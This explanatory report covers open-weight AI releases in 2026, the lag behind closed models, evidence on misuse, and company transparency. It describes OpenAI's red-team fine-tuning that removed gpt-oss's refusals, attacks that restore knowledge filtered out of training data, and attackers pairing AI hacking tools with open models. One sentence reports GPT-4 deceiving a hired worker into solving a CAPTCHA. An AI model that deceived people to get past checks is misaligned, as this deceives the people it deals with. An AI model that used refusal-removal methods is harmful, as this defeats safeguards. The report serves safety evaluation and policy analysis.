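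On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough for a laptop, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to give users and the government a reason to support it.

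Zuckerberg published his own reasons the same day in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that people are safer when many of them have powerful AI, since they can keep each other in check, and that the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to keep the powerful models they train to themselves. He also wanted American open models to be the best in the world. He opposed restricting access to foreign ones, but asked for looser American rules on training data and on distillation (training one model on another's output).

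Much of Zuckerberg's argument about power is about access, which a company can give people without releasing weights. If a billion people use an assistant on Meta's computers, each has a powerful AI, but Meta can change it or switch it off for everyone at once. He also wrote in the essay that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep its best weights private, and he promised only to resume releasing "some" open models.

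On 12 October, Meta launched *Muse Wonder* (2026), a closed model available to paying developers. Lambert judged it about as strong as the best models from OpenAI and Google on standard tests. Three days later, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Lambert thinks this was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although Meta had already moved on to version 1.3. He ranked it below Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both of which had been out for months.

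Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token. It can run on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This weakens Zuckerberg's earlier point that very large models are of little use to anyone but competitors, at least for models of this size. The licence is more of an obstacle than the hardware. It requires products to display "Built with Muse", and its restrictions extend to the model's output, so a company that trains another model on that output may be taking a legal risk. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only serious violations.

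Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, observed that Meta now had one model to sell and another to give away, but made no money directly from either. Meta lacked a sales force for business customers, and many of the buyers it needed would find the free model good enough. But he argued that open models can limit what everyone else charges without winning most of the market. In September, Mozilla put the best open model two points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index, at 30% of the price.

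Gillin (2026) reported in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that open-weight models' share of traffic on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service for developers, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The service makes it easy to switch between models, so the change elsewhere was probably smaller. Businesses told Gillin that they still used the best closed models for hard problems but did not need them for much of their work.

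The other new American model came from Reflection AI, a start-up that had raised $2 billion to build open models. Its *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* argued that people all over the world adapt open software and build it into their systems, so an open model could become a foundation for others' work. Reflection released its first model, Beam, on 16 October 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that Beam came 11th of the 12 open-weight models on one index, while Reflection was spending roughly $150 million a month renting computers. FutureSearch gave Reflection a 5% chance of having the best open-weight model before 2028. If few people choose Beam, it will not become a standard, and Reflection has no advertising business to pay for its next model.

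### Measuring the gap between open and closed models

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, using an index that scores models from different years on one scale. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, on 4 November 2026. The public could first use a closed model with at least that score, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so by this measure K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out.

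No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, because a closed model had first reached its level on 9 June. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
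| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lag rises steadily until somebody releases a better open model, and then drops suddenly. If K3 had remained the best open model until November, it would have been roughly 200 days behind the day before K3.1 Pro's release. Measuring the gap one day later would have led to a very different conclusion. The release dates of closed models also affect the lag. If Fable 5.1 scored well above 337, a somewhat better version of K3.1 Pro would still have been 64 days behind.

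Mozilla estimated the gap between open and closed models from a trend instead of single releases, using data on time horizons from the research group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. Closed models' horizons had been doubling every 5.5 months, and Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind. In that time closed models' horizons grow by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, so when the best closed model has a horizon of 12 hours, the best open one has a horizon of about seven.

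Mozilla found that open models' time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months. At that rate, a customer waiting for open models to get from seven hours to 12 would wait about 3.1 months. If the open and closed trends both continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. That seems doubtful, because developers can train on a better model's output only while they are behind.

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, puts the average gap at 8 points, or about four months. The gap had narrowed to 5 points by 1 September 2026, according to Mozilla. Both estimates are fairly close to Raschka's 93 days, given that his figures for single models vary by almost four months.

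Averages also hide differences between tasks, so how far behind open models seem can depend on the work they are used for. Kimi K3 came first on a test of building websites and was almost level with the best closed model at using a computer's command line. On a test of professional work, however, Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which means judges would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time.

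All these figures start from the day a closed model became available to the public. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models at the same level earlier. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that matches it three months after sales begin is six months behind what the company's own researchers had.

### What a lag of a few months is worth

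A company that withholds its weights for safety can expect somebody else to release a comparable model in roughly two to six months. That may be long enough to fix a known flaw in a web browser, but not to replace old software in thousands of hospitals. OpenAI gained a similar delay by withholding GPT-2 in 2019, and had two years with GPT-3.

No single closed company can much delay the date when an open model matches its own by guarding its weights more carefully, because that date depends on whoever makes the best open model. It might gain more time by also not selling access, which would keep competitors from training on the model's answers. But then the public couldn't use the model, and the company would lose the revenue.

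The lag also helps in judging how much difference a release made. Without Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December would have been no more than 177 days behind, because Ergo was available. K3.1 Pro therefore shortened the lag by at most 84 days. Muse Spark Open did not shorten it, because better open models were already available. But Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, so Muse Spark Open could still reach people whom the stronger models did not.

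A company that is behind can attract users fairly cheaply by releasing weights, because customers who want the best model would not have paid for its product anyway. But it has to keep releasing them, because a model three months behind the leading closed models will be nine months behind if its developer waits six months to replace it. Zuckerberg's promise to be open "generation after generation" therefore made commercial sense, but Meta's closed models of early 2026 gave developers reason to doubt it.

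A company near the frontier has more to lose by releasing its best weights. Meta released the weights of its best models while it was catching up, kept Muse Spark closed when it first reached the frontier, and released only an older version once it had Muse Wonder to sell. OpenAI similarly released the weights of gpt-oss but not GPT-5. Llama 3.1 is a partial exception because Meta released it only 71 days behind the leaders, but Meta was not selling access to a model of its own at the time. If Moonshot or DeepSeek overtook the American companies, it would have the same commercial reason to stop releasing its best weights.

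## What released weights have changed: evidence on benefit and harm, 2023 to 2026

By late 2026, people had been downloading the weights of capable language models for more than three years, which is long enough to look for effects. These effects are hard to measure because developers can't see what most people do with the weights, and because a criminal who used an open model might have committed the same crime without one.

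### Six steps for judging a threat

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk from one specific threat at a time. The table applies the steps to one of the paper's examples, hackers who use AI to search software for flaws automatically.

| Step | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Say what the threat is and who poses it | Lone hackers, small groups or governments use a model to find flaws they can exploit |
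| Describe the risk without open models | Considerable, because hackers have had automated tools for years and need only one flaw |
| Describe the defences without open models | Defenders run the same tools first, use several layers of protection, and pay people who report flaws |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model. Closed models might help them too, since searching for flaws is often legitimate and hard to forbid |
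| Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk | Fairly easily, because defenders can use AI too and have better access to their own systems |
| State the assumptions | Defenders keep their access to the best tools and actually use them, and better AI doesn't greatly favour attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from this threat was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but once someone had adapted an open image generator to depict a particular person, others could use it without any skill. Many of these generators run on a phone or laptop. There were already several documented cases of harm, and they saw no practical way to stop the models from spreading, though websites could still remove the images. So the clearest harm from open weights by early 2024 came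 from small image generators, not from the most capable language models.

They also checked seven earlier studies of different threats against the six steps, and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six didn't show how much open models had added to the danger, though their findings may still be correct. For example, a researcher might find that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, but not check whether the same information is on Wikipedia.

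The result depends on what the analyst compares a release with. Releasing a model's weights may add a lot of risk compared with web search, but little compared with offering the same model through an API whose safeguards people can get around. The method doesn't weigh harms against benefits, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. An assessment from February 2024 covers only the models and defences of that time.

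### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer that releases weights can't recall them or see how people use them, so it may never learn of misuse, let alone trace it to anyone. If one person trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests and shares the altered copy, others can download it without repeating the training.

Developers in China have also written about these problems. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out guidance from Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. The framework points out that a hospital could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it on harmless data. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it.

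Misuse of open models has some practical limits. The largest models need expensive hardware and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues expect most of the danger from them to come from well-resourced groups. Many users also rent an open model from a hosting company, which can watch for abuse much as OpenAI can. But a developer can't rely on either limit, so the framework recommends acting on warning signs earlier for an open-weight model than for a closed one. It leaves out the danger of AI escaping human control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that releasing weights makes this worse.

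### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Developers often test how reliably a new model refuses harmful requests, but these tests are not very informative about an open model, because users can remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps a few million dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build one this good from scratch.

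The researchers first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its other abilities did not suffer. They then gave separate versions extra training in biology and hacking, and compared these with o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below "High" risk. In biology, a model is at "High" risk if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

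| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point above o3 on one test and below it on the others |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About level with o3, and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below o3, with no clear gain from the extra training |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | 0% without hints, like every other model in the test |

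OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's safety advisory group concluded that even after the extra training, the model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most of the tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before that training. Both findings contributed to the decision to release it.

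OpenAI made only its own model, gpt-oss, more dangerous, and compared it with rival open models as released. An attacker could have improved those too, so this part of the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. The tests could also have made gpt-oss look safer than it was, because the researchers used a fairly small amount of training material, gave the model only simple tools, and didn't restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

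Wallace and colleagues did not test whether a person could do more harm with gpt-oss than without it. Most of their biology questions were harmless stand-ins for steps that an attacker might find difficult. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

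The study also couldn't test gpt-oss with software that people wrote later. Tools used with the weights improve even though the weights don't change, so the worst case may be more severe a year after release. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can train away a model's refusals, a developer could try to prevent the model from learning dangerous information in the first place. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections when it trained gpt-oss. Researchers who compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model trained on all of this text found no noticeable difference in biology knowledge.

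In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing far more. The team, mostly from EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter deleted every flagged document, about 8.4% of those in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a milder version used a second program to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

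The researchers tested the models on weapons-related biology that is not itself very dangerous. Such tests can mislead, since always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a version of 1,076 questions in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

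The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, added to finished models, had usually failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtering was still effective after 10,000. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the comparison safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

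This is a large improvement, but the attack was small. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips, which anyone could rent for a few hundred dollars at most. O'Brien and colleagues admit that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the collection they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to create. But they don't know how good the material would have to be.

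Filtering also didn't stop models from using information supplied to them. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Adding another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, largely prevented this. No model withstood an attack that combined supplied text with further training.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document may not need the model. This is convincing when the model only has to look up a fact, but less so for a much more capable model, which might combine fifty papers and work out why an experiment failed. Their own models were too weak to test this, since none had been trained as a chatbot and each was less than a hundredth of the size of Meta's Muse Spark Open.

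Later work gives some reason to think the method could work on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. The paper also mentions that other researchers improved some risky abilities of Evo 2, a model of DNA, by training it on material its developers had left out. Nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it isn't clear how much protection the filtering gave.

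Filtering also seems better at removing facts than attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing abusive text doesn't reliably stop a model from producing it, perhaps because abuse requires no specialised knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering is therefore unlikely to replace every other safeguard.

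Most leading developers do some filtering of their training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but they don't necessarily filter for the most serious dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes Reflection AI's open-weight model, mentions removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and says future filtering will target individual kinds of harm. Reflection AI, a well-funded American developer, apparently hadn't yet adopted the approach described in *Deep Ignorance* more than a year after that paper appeared.

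### Did the cyberattacks of 2026 need open weights?

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically. By November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was warning about AI attacks that used open models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had seen a sharp increase in AI-driven attacks since September. Attackers were combining AI hacking programs, which security professionals had built to test networks with the owners' permission, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to other companies' models. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

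The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access. Those counts would not be enough to establish how much harm open weights caused, because some attackers who used open models might otherwise have bought resold access and done as much damage. If 60 of every 100 attacks used open models, and 45 of those 60 would have happened anyway through resold access, open weights would be responsible for 15 attacks in 100.

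Many attackers would probably have switched, because the illegal market already existed and the NCSC said that the hacking programs exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave typical attackers no new abilities. But a company can close a stolen account and pass its records to the police, which it can't do when someone runs a model at home. A cheap model also makes more targets worth attacking, because a program that tries thousands of approaches uses a lot of tokens.

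It is also unclear whether the attackers ran the open models themselves. If they rented them from hosting companies, those companies could have noticed and stopped some of the attacks. In that case, better supervision of hosting companies would help without restricting the release of weights.

Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of this risk depended on defenders keeping up, which now looks less certain. The NCSC's David Chismon warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet mature. The agency's head said that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). As of 3 November, experts had not seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting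 flaws.

The agency also said that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But a small charity with no security staff may not have such security, and its losses still count as marginal harm if a cheap open model made it worth attacking. Open weights probably contributed to the rise in cyberattacks, but the public evidence doesn't show that they were necessary for most of it.

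### What people have gained

Some safety research is impossible without weights. Interpretability researchers, for example, study the calculations inside a model, which an API doesn't show. Open models also made the research in *Deep Ignorance* easier. It used Meta's Llama 3.3 to write the list of suspicious terms and adapted another open model to check the flagged documents. It also released its own models, so others can compare a model that never learned something with one that only learned not to reveal it. Kapoor and colleagues mention research that needs models without safety filters, such as simulating online behaviour, including abuse.

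Open models also let a hospital or a bank keep its records on its own computers. But there is little measured evidence of how often this happens, because developers can't see how others use the models they run themselves, whether for good or harm. The growth of open models on Vercel's AI Gateway doesn't measure this private use, since that traffic goes through an outside service.

The evidence on prices is better. At the prices Mozilla compared in September 2026, a business that spent $1 million a year on Claude Fable 5 could save about $700,000 by switching to the best open model, if that model did the work equally well. Nobody seems to have measured the total savings, or how much companies selling closed models have cut prices in response. The low prices of open models are also available to attackers.

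People also hope that open weights will stop a few companies from controlling AI. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may do, whereas others can change an open model to suit their own values. Open weights also spare small companies the cost of training. Renting the chips to train the Llama 2 family would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. But open models don't make it easier to enter the chip market, which a few companies dominate.

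Kapoor and colleagues hoped that open weights would lead to more varied models, so that one flaw would affect fewer products. Tse and colleagues worry that many products may instead depend on the same few open models and share their flaws. Either could happen, depending on how much people alter the models they download.

Open weights protect users from losing a model if its developer decides to withdraw it. OpenAI can retire a model that a researcher or business relies on, but Meta can't take back copies of Llama that people have already downloaded. This permanence is a large part of what users gain from a safe release, and it is also why a dangerous release is so serious.

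### American policy on open weights

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency, published the report in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, but advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

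On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. Under it, developers could give the government early access to a model so that officials could check it for cybersecurity dangers before wider release.

Reuters reported in *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) that the administration told AI companies on 4 August that it would not safety-test open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the same, citing three people familiar with the policy, and noted that open models were not yet as capable as the best American closed ones. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the exemption was for American companies' open models and that the White House did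 not plan to publish the framework.

About a week later, *WIRED* reported that officials expected to change this. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) described the plan as reversing, or at least softening, the earlier position. In *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), the Chinese news site ifeng added from the *WIRED* report that a White House official expected the framework to cover open models within months, once they became as capable as Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

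Some officials worried that the exemption would put open models at a disadvantage. If only closed models could get the government's approval, businesses might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper, and American companies might then stop developing them. But officials also recognised that testing, which could take up to 30 days, might slow development.

Testing before release is more important for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't withdraw an open model if someone later finds a danger. Waiting until open models reach a certain level makes sense only if officials can tell in advance which models will reach it. That seems feasible for an American company that cooperates, but the best open models come from China. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, scored higher on Raschka's index than any closed model publicly available before September, presumably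 including GPT-5.6. Under a voluntary American framework, the government can't test such a model before its release unless Moonshot agrees.

The government's other plans do not settle how it will treat open weights. In August it published a national security strategy for science and technology, which lists 12 areas of AI and autonomy that it considers critical. According to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026), the list does not mention open weights. The government does not present the list as complete, and the White House science office still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

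CBS News reported in September that the testing framework was still not public (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and The Information reported in November that officials were still withholding it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). By early December the White House had apparently not announced that the framework covered open models, so the last position it is known to have given companies was the August exemption. If officials have since changed the rule, outsiders can't see the new threshold or find out whether a developer that released a model above it had let the government test the model first.

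## What closed companies disclose about their models, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model directly, so most of what they know about it comes from its developer. In March 2023 OpenAI published a long technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, training data, training compute and training method. Three years earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the size of GPT-3 and a rough breakdown of its training data. Researchers have since tried to measure how much AI companies disclose, and lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure.

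### OpenAI's two reasons

OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become more important as models became more capable. He said GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to build, and many other companies wanted to build the same thing. Asked about OpenAI's earlier openness, he replied, "Flat out, we were wrong." He thought it made no sense to give away something as powerful as AGI.

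Sutskever had held that view since at least January 2016, when he told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it approached AGI. OpenAI had roughly followed the plan he proposed, so "wrong" is a strange word for what happened.

The competitive reason explains the omissions well, since publishing each missing detail would save a rival some experiments. The safety reason explains them less directly. Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has doesn't help a fraudster use it to write scam emails. But publishing how the model was built could narrow the gap between rivals and tempt them to take less care over safety, as Bostrom had feared.

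OpenAI was more open about the model's dangers. It attached a system card of about 60 pages describing how GPT-4 behaved before and after safety training. In one test by an outside group, the model got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. OpenAI also said it would share more technical details with outside advisers, who could help it weigh its reasons for secrecy against the scientific value of openness.

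### How a company earns a point

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. They score each company out of 100, with one point for each indicator, or item of information, that it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 34 indicators about what went into a model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about how people use it after release.

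One indicator is whether a developer names the five largest sources of data from its own products that it used to build the model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes a sample answer that would earn the point, in which a company names its chatbot and its social media platform as the only two sources. OpenAI disclosed nothing on this subject for its model o3, so it scored 0.

Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle their disagreements. In 2025 they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores. They send the results to each company, which can correct them or disclose more. These responses raised the scores by almost 10 points on average.

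The index measures what companies disclose about their practices, regardless of whether those practices are good. A company that trained its model on every customer's private conversations could earn a point by disclosing it, while a company that used none of them would earn nothing if it didn't say so. Every indicator also counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing a list of changes to its model as for publishing tests of the model's dangers. The total score therefore gives a rough idea of how forthcoming a company is, but it is a poor guide to whether the company has disclosed what matters most.

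### How much of the fall was real

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
| Midjourney | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
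| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |

Most of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only about 6 points, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5, whereas the five companies that dropped out had averaged more than 60.

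The questions also changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised, and only 9 were the same. Some became stricter. Companies could previously earn a point for saying that their language model was capable of "text generation", which the researchers decided was no use to anyone. Wan and colleagues mention the new indicators as a possible cause of the decline but don't estimate their effect, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining 6 points the new indicators explain. Despite the changes, IBM gained 31 points and the business software company Writer gained 16.

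Scores also depend on who prepares the report. All nine companies prepared their own in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile the reports for Anthropic and Mistral, mostly from public sources. Reports prepared by companies scored about twice as high on average, partly because the companies used them to reveal new information. This difference probably explains some of Mistral's fall from 55 to 18. The researchers also scored a closed Mistral model in 2025, after scoring an open-weight one in 2024.

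The industry as a whole changed much less than the averages suggest, but several important companies did become more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta had said it trained an earlier model on 16,000 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use. It also published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

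Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek a score of 32 and Alibaba 26, although both released their models' weights, and gave Writer 72, although its model was closed. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

### What system cards leave out

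The index also shows which subjects a company avoids. The table gives the share of points that OpenAI (o3), Anthropic (Claude 4) and DeepSeek (R1) earned on six subjects in 2025.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the training data came from | 8% | 25% | 17% |
| Computing used in training | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Design of the model | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% |
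| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 57% | 0% |

OpenAI and Anthropic put much of what they disclose about risks and safeguards into system cards. These describe which dangers the company considered, how the model did on tests of them, which outside groups took part, and what the company did to make the model safer. They include little about how the company built it. DeepSeek's disclosures are nearly the reverse, and are more useful to someone who wants to build a similar model than to someone deciding whether DeepSeek's is safe to use.

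Later system cards can also be less informative than earlier ones. OpenAI explained in GPT-4's card how it used software and human reviewers to detect misuse, and how it warned, suspended or banned repeat offenders. Wan and colleagues found much less about these practices in the card for o3.

Even the test results in a system card are hard to check. Twelve of the thirteen companies in the index published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. No company disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Only four companies published tests of risks when they released their models, and only IBM's were repeatable. A model that refuses blunt requests for help with a murder may still help someone who claims to be writing a crime novel. If a company reports that its model refused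 99% of dangerous requests, readers can't tell which kind it tested unless they can see the requests.

A model card is also of limited use if it comes late. People had been using Gemini 2.5 for weeks before Google published its card. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* mentions this delay, which led to criticism from British lawmakers.

The companies give different reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive advantages. Google was more specific, saying that details of its training data could help someone poison the data by planting harmful material in it, and that the amount of computing it used, combined with other details, could help competitors and "bad actors" work out its methods.

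The worry about data poisoning is reasonable if Google would have to name the exact websites it copies, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to say how much of the data is in English. Wan and colleagues suggest other motives, which companies have less reason to publicise. Authors and publishers were suing several AI companies over training data, and disclosing a model's risks could help anyone who later sued over harm it caused.

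IBM shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It even disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million. But IBM sells AI to other businesses, which take on some of the legal risk from a model and want to know what is in it. IBM also had less to lose, since few rivals would be eager to copy a $10 million model when others cost far more. Its score is therefore good evidence that disclosure is practical, but weaker evidence that it would do little harm to OpenAI or Google.

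### Announced, but not for everyone

Companies sometimes describe models that most people can't use. On 30 September 2026, Google said it would for now give only a restricted group access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported that in November OpenAI limited a cybersecurity model to vetted users.

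The case for vetting is especially clear in cybersecurity. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software helps both the software's maintainers and criminals who want to extort the hospital. If the maintainers get the model three months before the criminals do, they can fix some of the flaws first. OpenAI tried to gain time in a similar way with GPT-2, but hospitals can do more with three months' warning of a specific flaw than newspaper readers could with nine months' warning about fake text.

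A company that withholds a finished model also loses sales, which makes its stated concern about safety more believable. But it might also withhold the model because it is short of computing power or hopes that exclusivity will impress investors. The users it selects for access can test the model themselves, but may have agreed to keep some of their findings confidential. Everyone else has to rely on the company's description.

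A company can also disclose nothing about a model. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models that could find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The Transparency Index would not cover such a model, because it scores each company on a flagship model that the company has released.

### What the law requires

Three laws now require some disclosure from the developers of the most capable models. Each divides the information between the public and officials.

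| Law | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | A summary of the training data | The model's design, size, training method and computing, on request. For the most powerful models, also reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's safety framework, and a report with each new model | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from models that the company uses internally |
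| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | Incident reports, generally within 72 hours |

The EU's duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, a category that includes all the well-known language models, began on 2 August 2025. Regulators could issue fines for breaches from August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Companies must publish a summary that names the main collections of training data and lists the websites that supplied the most text. The summary does not have to identify individual works, so a novelist might learn that a company had copied a large library of books but not whether hers was included.

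EU officials can ask developers for almost everything that OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. This includes a model's size and training method, which the law doesn't require developers to publish. Developers must also give companies that build products on a model enough information to understand what it can and can't do.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories that develop the most powerful models agree to send officials a safety framework and a report on each model, and to publish summaries if needed to deal with the risks. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing their other documentation. By December 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed all of it and xAI had signed part, according to Wan and colleagues. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed, but they must still obey the law if they offer their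 models in Europe.

SB 53 came into force in January 2026 and concentrates on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit such risks. With each new model, they also have to summarise their assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They generally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services.

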